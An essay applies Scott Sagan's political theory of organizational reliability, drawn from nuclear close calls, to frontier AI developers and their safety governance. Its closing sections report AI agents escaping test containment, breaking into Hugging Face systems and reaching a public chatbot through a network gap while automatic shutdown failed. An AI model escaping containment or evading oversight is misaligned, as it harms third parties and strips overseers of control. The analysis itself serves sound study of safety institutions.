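# Scott Sagan's Political Theory of Organizational Reliability and AI Developers

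## Nuclear close calls and two theories of accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, has spent much of his career studying how military organizations handle nuclear weapons. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines whether the Cold War record shows that the United States ran its arsenal safely, as scholars, policy-makers and the public mostly concluded. In more than four decades, no American nuclear weapon accidentally caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm started a war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in formerly classified archives, and much of the book is an argument about what they prove.

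### Two theories

The question concerns organizational reliability, an organization's capacity to run a hazardous technology for long periods without serious failure. Two schools of thought had already given opposite accounts of this capacity.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999). He wrote of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that "the system caused the accident, not the operators." He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, a view called normal accidents theory. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in many ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow a fixed order and schedule with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone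 can work out what it is. Sagan's chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, applies both terms to nuclear arsenals. Large arsenals and their command systems are necessarily complex. They are tightly coupled by design, because a force that must retaliate promptly under attack cannot have much slack.

High reliability theory, the more optimistic of the two, began at Berkeley. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts writes that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the research in the mid-1980s and that Karl Weick soon joined. They studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, and concluded that good design, training and culture can keep such operations very safe. In a passage reproduced in the essay *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan called the theory's main assumption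 plausible: organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties."

The two theories clash on four points that matter for the nuclear cases.

High reliability theorists expect leaders to put avoiding serious failures first and to say so consistently. Normal accidents theorists reply that safety is only one goal among several. Some leaders may care about it most, while others care more about output, the size of their own unit or their next promotion.

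The Berkeley view is that an organization can build a reliable whole out of unreliable parts through redundancy, the use of overlapping checks or components so that one can catch another's failure. Perrow and Sagan thought that extra layers could also make a system more complex and more opaque. They worried about common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent checks.

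The two camps also disagree about culture and discipline. High reliability theorists argue that if an organization recruits and trains people well enough, those closest to a danger will respond correctly without waiting for orders. Sagan saw a drawback to strong socialization, because members come to worry about the organization's reputation, look down on outsiders and internal critics, and sometimes cover things up.

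Finally, high reliability theorists expect organizations to learn by trial and error, helped by simulation. Sagan doubted this because leaders have reason to blame a low-level operator, which clears the leaders and is easier than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they have reason not to report what went wrong.

### How Sagan tested them

Sagan chose nuclear weapons partly because they were a hard case for the theory he came to favour: high reliability theory seemed most likely to work there. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides on the book's first chapter, lists his reasons. There had been no accidental detonation or accidental war, US leaders gave very high priority to preventing such a war, and the armed forces can isolate, socialize and discipline their members to a degree few civilian employers can.

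The number of close calls alone cannot show which theory is right, a problem Sagan called a Catch-22. Each close call suggests danger, but something also stopped it from becoming an accident, so a defender of the system can count it as another success for the safeguards.

To get around this, Sagan looked for places where the theories lead to different predictions. He identified where complexity and tight coupling should cause trouble, then searched archives and interviewed participants to see whether it had. Under high reliability theory, he should find few dangerous incidents, safeguards that caught them early, and procedures that improved afterwards. Under normal accidents theory, he should find many incidents, some in combinations nobody had foreseen and some caused by the safety measures themselves, with little change afterwards. Secrecy slowed the search, and he got some of the key documents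 only through Freedom of Information requests.

### A bear at Duluth

On 22 October 1962, early in the Cuban missile crisis, US air defence commanders loaded their interceptors with their primary weapons, which for many were nuclear rockets. They then sent roughly a third of the available aircraft in the upper Midwest to outlying fields, where a Soviet strike was less likely to hit them. Sagan told Racket in *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that the plan was to destroy whole formations of Soviet bombers with 1.5-kiloton explosions in the air. Each F-106 interceptor carried only one man, so nothing but the pilot's training and determination kept the weapon from being used.

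One of the outlying fields was Volk Field, an Air National Guard base in Wisconsin that was not ready to host aircraft for long. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a declassified official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, reports that planners had expected aircraft to remain at such bases for only a few hours. Most of the bases had a single, non-tactical line to their control centres, and the command had to rush to find control-tower operators.

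Around midnight on 25 October a guard at the air defence control centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and fired at it. The sabotage alarm went out to other bases. At Volk Field, Sagan found, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. The pilots believed it and started their engines. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the aircraft. One of the pilots, Dan Barry, recalled in 2009 that he had almost expected to see incoming missiles.

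The official history, by McMullen and colleagues, instead places the confusing klaxon at Duluth itself, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the signal and sent its alert aircraft towards take-off as a precaution. They were recalled before they left the ground. The squadron had moved aircraft to Volk Field on 23 October, so the historians may have conflated the two airfields, or there may have been confusion at both. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of nuclear mishaps draws on several accounts, follows Sagan wherever they disagree because he cites original sources throughout. In both versions, an intruder alarm at one site set nuclear-armed aircraft moving because crews could not tell one signal from another.

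Sagan told Racket that many more steps lay between a take-off and all-out war. He stressed a more limited danger, that of pilots flying nuclear-armed, single-seat aircraft in the belief that the war had started. McMullen and colleagues report that the alert klaxon system at Duluth was changed after the incident to prevent a repetition. This gives some support to the optimists, since high reliability theorists expect organizations to learn in this way.

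The same history also shows, less reassuringly, that people can disagree about what putting safety first requires. During the crisis, the Continental Air Defense Command ordered units to remove the ejection cartridge from any aircraft ferrying a nuclear weapon, so that the pilot could not drop the weapon. This conflicted with Air Force safety rules, which let a pilot jettison a weapon if landing with it was the greater risk, and the weapons were highly susceptible to fire. The 28th Air Division, in the western United States, protested and told its units to stop ferrying weapons. It complied after its superiors answered that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the order. Both sides could claim to be acting for safety, since the order presumably protected people below from a falling bomb and the rules guarded against a fire on landing. The higher command settled which hazard took priority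 by virtue of its rank.

### The tape at Moorestown

On 28 October, three days after the Duluth alarm, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters that watched for attacks, received a warning that a nuclear-armed missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers learned that the warning was false only when the predicted explosion did not happen. A radar operator had put a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba into the system, and the officers in the control room mistook the simulation for a real attack.

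The radar was at Moorestown, New Jersey. Operators used it and two others, in Texas and Alabama, to watch for launches from Cuba during the crisis. Accounts disagree about whether a satellite added to the confusion. Craig's *Testing Organisation Man* (*International Relations*, 2012) puts the radar in Alabama and describes a satellite appearing near Cuba just as the tape began to run. The encyclopedia entry *Falling Leaves (radar network)* places the tape in New Jersey and describes the satellite as a separate false track, over Georgia, later the same day.

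Perrow's two features are easy to see in this case. The test signal and the real warning travelled through the same system, and the people receiving them could not tell them apart. A missile from Cuba would have needed only minutes to reach Florida, which left almost no time to check. The alarm ended when no report of a strike came from Tampa. This check was reliable, but it could detect a missile only after it had landed, which was too late to be useful.

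Sagan judged that the military learned very little from this incident. The relevant procedures did not change, and higher authorities either never heard of the problem or did not recognize it as serious. A later episode supports his judgment. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* show that in November 1979 somebody mistakenly used an exercise tape on a NORAD computer and again produced a false warning of attack. This time US bomber and missile forces took alert actions, and Moscow complained of "extreme danger."

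### The bomber over Thule

The third case concerns redundancy, and Sagan gave it its own chapter. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union developed missiles that could reach the United States. The Americans responded by building a chain of warning radars, including one at Thule in Greenland, and planned to launch their vulnerable bombers as soon as warning came. But if the link to Thule went dead, they would not know whether communications had failed or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the radar.

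NORAD responded by installing sensors at the base that would signal a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, wanted to be completely sure and to have a source of warning under its own control. It kept a B-52 circling over Thule so that the crew could see whether the base was still there. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* confirms that this monitoring was secret. The aircraft came from SAC's airborne alert force and, like the force's other bombers, carried thermonuclear weapons.

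On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cockpit of the B-52 on this duty, call sign Hobo 28. According to Air Force Times' *The last flight of Hobo 28* (2017), the crew of seven had orders to keep the radar base in constant view. They had to eject, and the bomber hit the ice seven miles west of the base. Military.com's *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland ...* (2026) reports that the conventional explosives in all four hydrogen bombs detonated. Safety mechanisms in the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion. The Air Force's safety magazine, USAF Nuclear Safety (1969), reported that the aircraft's records showed no sign of maintenance malpractice.

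If one bomb had produced a nuclear explosion close to the base, the radar would have gone off the air, the sensors would have signalled a nuclear blast, and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to determine whether the base had been attacked would have vanished. Planners saw these three sources of information as backups for one another, but the same accident would have made all three point wrongly to a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this. Civilians ended the airborne alert programme in 1968 after a series of B-52 crashes, but SAC went on planning to fly nuclear-armed bombers over the Thule radar in future crises.

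Thule is the strongest evidence of the three cases against high reliability theory, because the extra check was itself the hazard, whereas at Duluth and Moorestown the checks merely failed. It is also the case in which an engineered safeguard most plainly worked, since the design of the bombs kept the crash from becoming a nuclear explosion.

### What the close calls prove

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal accidents theory. Close calls had occurred where complexity and tight coupling made them likely, and the responses to them were poor. His bleakest example of a poor response comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. At the height of the missile crisis, officers there seriously breached the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. When an investigation followed, someone altered the evidence to keep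 higher authorities from finding out. In October 1973, during a brief alert in the Arab-Israeli war, commanders repeated accident-prone operations from 1962.

Sagan anticipated the main objection, which is that the close calls may show the defences were deep enough, since no catastrophe followed. The record of near misses is consistent with both luck and a well-defended system. Blair (2014), reviewing later archival work by the journalist Eric Schlosser, cites a document listing at least 1,200 US nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. He finds it remarkable that none exploded full-scale on US soil, and gives part of the credit to the scientists and engineers who worked on weapon safety. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter in 1979 that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. McMullen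 and colleagues describe poor runways, missing equipment and too few guards at length, but still call the safety record of the 1962 dispersal excellent.

In Craig's account, Sagan replies that one has to look at what actually stopped each event. In the missile crisis, this was often individual common sense, the restraint of people outside the organization, or luck. For example, when an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia during the crisis, the Soviet fighter pilots sent to intercept it did not shoot, and no American procedure was responsible for their restraint.

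This reply is strong but not conclusive. At Volk Field an officer checked before letting aircraft go, and at NORAD nobody took irrevocable action before the predicted time of impact. Sagan can attribute this to luck in who was on duty, while a high reliability theorist can attribute it to training and delegated authority, since the theory includes decisions by people close to the danger. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how often other officers in the same position would have done the same, which a handful of incidents cannot show. Close calls alone also do not establish a failure rate. Craig, who largely sides with Sagan, notes that SAC authorized some 20 million miles of B-52 flights around the end of the crisis without one reported accident.

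The cases do show that a record without catastrophes had concealed serious failures, some of them from the responsible commanders, so the record alone could not show that the system was safe. Sagan concluded similarly, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military had done its job "with less success than we knew" but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. In his view, competent organizations had built these systems and then learned little from their faults. He attributed this to conflicting interests and unequal power inside the organizations, an argument he took further in a 1994 article.

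## Sagan's argument that interests and power shape reliability

Sagan's article "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability" appeared in December 1994 in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, as part of a symposium on his book *The Limits of Safety*. In the symposium, Todd La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley research, objected to Sagan's portrait of his group. Perrow supported the book, describing it in his title as an "enhancement" of accident theory. La Porte and Rochlin answered Perrow, and Sagan's article closed the exchange. In the book, Sagan had compared how well two existing theories fit the nuclear record. In the article, he proposed a political theory of reliability, in which conflicting interests and unequal power inside an organization shape how safe it is.

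### Four premises

This report reconstructs Sagan's argument as four numbered premises. It draws on passages that the safety scientist Sidney Dekker and the anthropologist James Nyce quote from his article, and on Sagan's other writing from the same period.

1. The units and individuals in a hazardous organization want different things, and safety is one aim among several.
2. The powerful settle these conflicts, and they may not bear the cost of an accident.
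3. The powerful also influence what people report and which explanation of a failure prevails.
4. The organization therefore learns in a biased way, even where its leaders sincerely want safety.

The first premise is the best documented in Sagan's own words. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* he describes organizations as "groups of self-interested and competitive subunits and actors" and says the way they choose their goals is intensely political. He takes from Perrow the idea that conflict comes from how an organization divides its work, regardless of its members' personalities. Sales and production departments quarrel in every firm, and in the armed forces the people who operate a weapon and their commanders often want different things. *Limites da Segurança*, a set of Portuguese lecture slides on the 1993 book, adds that middle managers with their own priorities make many of the decisions.

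Airline pilots are a hard case for this premise, since a pilot dies in the same crash as the passengers and commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate. Sagan's theory can accommodate this, because it predicts a good record where interests align. But shared fate cannot be the whole explanation, because air traffic controllers are safe on the ground and air traffic control is one of the Berkeley group's standard examples of success. The engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues, suggests two reasons for that success in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). The first is that safety is the purpose of air traffic control, so prioritizing it is easy. The second is that engineers have divided the airspace into sectors with ample distance between aircraft, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake. The first reason concerns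 interests and the second concerns coupling, and aviation's record alone cannot show how much each contributes.

Two naval examples give the premise some further support. The Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime, as Leveson and colleagues point out, speed and other military goals compete with the safety of the aircraft and even of the ship. Leveson and colleagues also describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. In 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme to a failure of hull integrity, and hardly anyone in the Navy could gain from taking chances with flooding. In both examples an organization did well where its members had little to disagree about, but they were also working with stable technology they understood thoroughly,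 which may matter just as much.

Another difficulty for Sagan's argument is that managers can misjudge their own interests. Leveson's team modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, mainly because haste created rework, and seriously harmed safety. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget, which surprised the managers. Some apparent conflicts between safety and production may therefore arise because managers misjudge what helps production. People still act on the interests they believe they have, so Sagan's premise holds, but in such cases showing managers the figures might help more than redistributing power.

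### Who decides, and who explains

The aircraft carrier is a weaker counterexample to the second premise than it first appears. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but that sailor cannot order a risky one. An aborted landing usually just sends the aircraft around again into nearly empty sky, so senior officers lose little in peacetime by delegating the decision. It would be more informative to know how often juniors stop operations when stopping has serious drawbacks.

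The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is a harder test for the clause about bearing the cost. NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol both had a great deal to lose from an accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, and the shuttle disintegrated after 73 seconds, killing all seven crew members.

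So the prospect of a disaster that would damage the whole organization does not reliably make its decision-makers cautious. The second premise is more plausible if it concerns how a decision affects the person who makes it, and when. A refusal by Thiokol's managers would have displeased a major customer that same day, while an accident was only a possibility and would mostly harm the crew. This reading goes beyond anything Sagan is known to have written about the case, but other work on NASA supports it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite an analysis of the agency's contractors, who find it harder to report bad news when their firm could lose a prime customer. Beliefs about what advances a career can work against safety in the same way.

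Sagan is more explicit about explanations of failure. Even when an organization cannot hide a failure, he wrote, the interpretation that the most powerful actors favour "will often take precedence". He thought this was why inquiries so often blame the operator instead of faulty design or mismanagement. Dekker and Nyce (2014), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, apply the point to two Boeing 737 crashes. The manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal, but the fault was in the rudder's power-control units. The fix was very expensive, and this kind of crash did not happen again after it was made.

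The 737 case only partly supports the premise. Boeing, a powerful company, promoted the explanation that suited it, but that explanation did not prevail in inquiries where others also had a voice. If the same dispute had arisen inside the company, Boeing's managers would have been judging their own product. If the third premise is right, the findings should depend heavily on whether the investigator is independent.

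The fourth premise is the conclusion of the argument, and it is hardest to apply to leaders who sincerely want to learn. According to *Limites da Segurança*, Sagan found obstacles to learning that did not come from a lack of interest among managers. The people who knew about serious failures had strong reasons not to expose them, so even a leader who wanted the truth could receive a softened version. The repair of the confusing klaxon at Duluth shows that such organizations do sometimes learn, but changing an alarm presumably cost little and threatened nobody's position. The premise implies that organizations will learn quickly when a lesson requires little sacrifice and slowly when it would hurt the interests or reputation of someone important. Sagan's nuclear cases fit that pattern but are too few to establish it.

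Sagan's remedy, as Dekker and Nyce report it, was modest. He proposed making conflicts of interest more visible and urged a "constant awareness that politics pervades organizations that manage hazardous technologies". Seeing these conflicts would help a leader judge how far to trust a reassuring report, but it would not by itself protect an employee who writes an unwelcome one.

### Rival explanations

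Perrow argued that a plant's structure, meaning its complexity and tight coupling, would lead to accidents even if everyone there wanted only safety. Sagan added interests and power, both of which can differ between two organizations running the same machinery. The theories are compatible, and the Portuguese slides list conflicts of interest among four reasons why Sagan was more pessimistic than Perrow. Perrow also wrote about interests, remarking in a 1984 passage quoted by Dekker and Nyce that blaming operators spares a company the cost of shutdowns and redesign, and spares its managers a threat to their positions.

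In sharper contrast, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She attributes it to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from what they once considered safe because each earlier departure ended without disaster. On previous flights, NASA's engineers had seen damage to the O-rings, which sealed the joints of the booster rockets. They judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the next such judgement easier. NASA routinely accepted problems in this way. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components and, at any time, over 3,000 waivers, each permitting flight with a problem not fully resolved.

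Normalization, as Vaughan describes it, can happen without a clash of interests, since everyone involved may sincerely believe that the risk is small. The *Challenger* disaster contains evidence for both her account and Sagan's. NASA flew for years with damaged seals, which looks like normalization. Managers then overruled the engineers before launch, which looks like a conflict that the more powerful side won. Interests and normalization may also have worked together. NASA needed frequent flights to justify its budget, which made some deviations convenient to accept, and out of habit people could then have come to sincerely believe they were safe.

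Evidence of people's private opinions before an accident would help to distinguish the two accounts. If Vaughan is right, those opinions should roughly match the official assessment, but if interests were distorting the reports, people should have been more worried in private than on paper.

The choice between them also affects the remedy. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan criticizes the legal system's reliance on punishment to control organizations, because this approach stresses consequences and ignores how people form their preferences. A similar doubt applies to changing reporting lines, since an independent inspector who has absorbed the same engineering culture may also see nothing unusual in a damaged seal.

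Sagan and Vaughan both disagree with those who blame managers for knowingly trading lives for profit. *The Launch of STS-51L*, a review essay on Vaughan's book, says that she at first considered the idea that managers were "amoral calculators", but her method led her to drop it. Sagan's theory allows for deliberate wrongdoing, such as the altering of evidence at Malmstrom, but does not require it. Silbey (2009), in a critique of research on safety culture, urges scholars to study "competing sets of legitimate interests", a phrase that fits most of what Sagan describes. For example, a production manager who pushes to meet a delivery date is doing the job as the company defined it.

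### Two plants with the same procedures

Two hypothetical chemical plants have identical equipment, training and written procedures. At one, the inspectors answer to the production manager, who decides their pay and promotion. At the other, they answer to a safety director who reports directly to the board.

| Explanation | Expected difference between the plants |
| --- | --- |
| Perrow's structural argument | Little or none in accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions, because complexity and coupling are the same |
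| High reliability theory | Small, provided that leaders at both plants put safety first and the culture is equally strong |
| Vaughan's normalization of deviance | Small, if inspectors at both plants grow used to the same anomalies |
| Knowing trade of lives for profit | Depends on the character of the managers, more than on the reporting line |
| Sagan's political theory | Substantial: inspectors at the dependent plant stop work less often and rate the same defect as less serious |

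These are inferences from the theories, and a few need qualifying. High reliability theorists also care about reporting lines. *High reliability organizations* mentions that some treatments of the subject stress an empowered safety executive outside the control of production managers. Such a theorist could therefore also expect the independent plant to do better, and would attribute this to good design. Sagan's theory more specifically predicts that the gap should widen when orders are running late and narrow when demand is slack, because stopping the line is much worse for the production manager in a busy month.

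The dependent plant may well look safer in its records, because its inspectors write up fewer defects. The Portuguese slides raise a similar doubt about aircraft carriers, since the Navy keeps the records that outsiders use to judge them. A fair test would need a measure that neither plant controls. Outside auditors could, for instance, introduce harmless defects and count how many each group of inspectors found, reported and acted on.

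The organization chart also doesn't show for certain who is independent. If the inspectors at the independent plant hope to move into better-paid production jobs, they have some of the same reasons to be agreeable.

### Objections

In "A Strawman Speaks Up", his contribution to the symposium, La Porte complained that Sagan had turned a set of field studies into a general theory of how to prevent accidents, which the Berkeley group had never put forward, and had then tested it against Perrow's. Sagan has a partial defence. In the passage from his book that *High reliability organizations* reproduces, he expressly denied that his opponents had "a naive belief" in perfect human rationality. La Porte's objection about scope is stronger, because describing a few unusual organizations does not amount to claiming that others can copy them.

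But this dispute is more about the book's contest between two theories than about the political theory. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that agreement on goals in high reliability organizations was unequivocal. If they were right, Sagan's first premise barely applied to the organizations the Berkeley group studied, and those organizations' good records do not count against his political theory.

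Leveson and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the whole debate, arguing that reliability and safety are different properties. In engineering, a component is reliable if it meets its specification, while safety means freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts and still crashed. Its legs produced spurious signals when they deployed during the descent, as expected. The software treated these as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

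The distinction between reliability and safety only slightly weakens Sagan's argument as a matter of wording, because he used "reliability" for the avoidance of serious failures, which is close to safety. The substantive objection is harder to answer. The lander accident required no selfish motive, because it happened when the designers missed an interaction. The political theory does not explain accidents of this kind, and its defenders should probably concede that. It is better suited to hazards that somebody in the organization knew about, or could have discovered, and that nobody fixed. For those hazards, the distinction is useful to Sagan because it shows how each side can claim to be doing well. An inspector who halts a production line makes the plant less reliable by the production manager's measure but safer by everyone else's.

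Dekker and Nyce criticise safety researchers for usually treating power as a possession that some people have and use against others, and they discuss Sagan's article as part of that literature. They prefer to see power as a process that runs through all safety work, including its forms, procedures and categories. Many hospitals, for example, use a standard procedure to decide whether a mistake was an honest error or reckless behaviour. Managers apply this seemingly neutral procedure, and staff differ by rank in how fair they find the results, with doctors viewing them most favourably and nurses least. Nurses also have power, because they can choose how urgently to describe a patient's symptoms or threaten to use the incident-reporting system against a doctor.

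This adds to the third premise and exposes a gap in the example of the two plants. The inspectors at the independent plant might still grade defects on a scale that the production department wrote, and the department would then keep much of its old influence despite the new reporting line.

Dekker and Nyce also suggest that investigators may blame operators because causes are easier to demonstrate the closer they are to the accident, not because anyone is protecting themselves. If closeness is all that matters, investigators with no stake in the result should blame operators about as often as a company's own investigators do.

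### What would count against the theory

A theory of interests can seem to explain any outcome, because a researcher can infer from a good safety record that members' interests were aligned, and can always find somebody who stood to gain from carelessness after an accident. Perrow had the same problem with coupling. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they failed. Their solution was to examine each system's design directly. Researchers can similarly examine interests before looking at the safety record, by establishing who controls an inspector's pay and promotion, who can overrule an order to stop work, what that person would lose from a delay, and who would suffer in an accident.

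With those facts fixed in advance, several findings would count against Sagan:

- Companies take inspectors out of the production manager's control, and the inspectors report no more defects and stop work no more often than before.
- Organizations correct faults that are costly or embarrassing to senior people as quickly as equally dangerous faults that are not.
- Internal inquiries blame design and management as often as outside inquiries into similar accidents do.
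- Confidential interviews show that staff were generally no more worried about a hazard than the official reports were. This would favour Vaughan.

Sagan claims that conflicting interests make organizations less reliable, not that aligned interests prevent all accidents, so a single accident in an organization with well-aligned interests would not refute this. Comparing companies can mislead because a company that chooses to make its inspectors independent probably has leaders who already care more about safety, and that alone might explain its better record. The most convincing evidence would come from a regulator that required every plant in an industry to make its inspectors independent, starting on different dates at different plants. Sagan could use the nuclear archives to show that particular commanders had reasons to hide or ignore a problem, but he could not compare the American arsenal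 with a similar one run under different lines of authority.

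## Competing interests and the power to stop work at AI developers

Several companies now train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they do similar work under different charters and lines of authority. They allow roughly the comparison that Sagan lacked for nuclear arsenals, but hardly anyone has used his theory to make it. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, cites *The Limits of Safety* for the point that operators often have to trade safety against performance. The surrounding argument, that AI systems are opaque, fast and tightly coupled, mostly follows Perrow. Maas comes closer to Sagan when remarking that developers with a software deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks minor.

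*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses Sagan in one sentence, about how political pressure and bureaucratic interest shape the behaviour of organizational units, and bases its analysis on Vaughan. Sagan's *Curriculum Vitae*, dated January 2026, lists no book or article about AI developers, so most of what his theory implies about these companies has to be inferred.

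### Who gains, who is harmed and who can stop a release

Sagan's first two premises suggest asking what each group with a stake in a new model wants, and what power it has to settle conflicts with the others. The answers below are inferences from ordinary incentives, and individuals will differ.

| Group | What a release offers them | What an accident would cost them | Means of stopping a release |
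| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior executives | Revenue, investment, a lead over rivals | Reputation, lawsuits, perhaps their jobs | Can refuse it outright |
| Investors | A higher valuation | At most the money they put in | Indirect, through funding and board seats |
| Product teams | Met targets, bonuses, promotion | Little, unless someone traces the fault to them | Can report problems and slow their own work |
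| Safety staff | Gains on any shares they hold | Blame, and the harm they were hired to prevent | Usually advice |
| Other employees with shares | Personal wealth | A fall in the share price | Little alone, a great deal together |
| The public | Useful products | Most of the physical and financial harm | Courts, regulators and the press, usually afterwards |

The people who can most easily stop a release also lose the most by stopping it, and they lose it right away. An accident might never happen, and much of the harm from one would fall on outsiders.

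The worst accidents people fear from AI would harm everyone, including executives and their families, so AI developers have some of the same incentive for safety as an airline pilot, who would die with the passengers. Competition can weaken this incentive even for people who take the danger seriously. An executive who believes that a rival will build the same system next month may think that stopping would barely reduce the danger but would certainly hurt the company.

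Owning shares in the company can give safety staff conflicting incentives. A researcher whose savings are mostly in the company's stock has reason to hope that a launch goes ahead but also to fear a scandal. Which incentive is stronger may depend on how soon the researcher can sell the stock.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published rules on dangerous capabilities, sets out formal authority fairly clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The advisers therefore have no veto under these rules. Their influence depends on what happens when they and the leadership disagree, which an organization chart cannot show.

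### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that had full legal control of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The crisis also put at risk a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

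OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the decision last. Employees could leave and a major investor could hire them, which would have made the company nearly worthless, although neither had a vote. This fits Sagan's second premise well but provides little evidence about safety. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. Many of the employees who signed the letter calling for Altman's return probably thought the board had acted badly, so money alone does not explain the letter.

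The departures from OpenAI in May 2024 concerned safety. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control future AI systems more capable than people, resigned. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

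If Leike's account is accurate, whoever allocated the computers settled the conflict without anyone having to overrule a safety decision. Barkett and colleagues cite public departures from several leading developers as evidence that safety concerns may not influence release decisions. This evidence is one-sided, because employees who think their company handles safety well have less reason to resign.

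### Anthropic's change of commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in its 2023 safety framework to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would be less able to do useful safety research.

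Critics saw the change as a retreat. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organizers also cited the February decision. Anthropic rejects this reading. In August, it maintained that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

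Under Sagan's theory, an organization that writes its own rules will tend to loosen them as they become more burdensome to follow. The change fits that expectation, but it also fits the company's explanation, since a developer that cared only about safety could sincerely conclude that pausing alone would do harm. A record of who inside Anthropic wanted the change would be better evidence. The political theory would explain little if the safety staff proposed it and people with commercial targets were indifferent, and much more if the proposal came from the people a pause would have hurt most.

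Anthropic still halted some work after dropping the commitment. The Chinese business daily 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that after Claude models escaped test environments in three incidents, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. Based on Sagan's theory, one would expect a company to protect its product teams.

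### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's recent conduct challenges the theory more directly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

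OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models did. It moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, which gave those researchers priority for computing resources, roughly the reverse of the situation Leike had complained about two years earlier.

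A second, broader pause followed. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

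OpenAI later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It announced this on 25 September, and the pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI will not resume training the affected model, so it also gave up whatever it had spent on that run.

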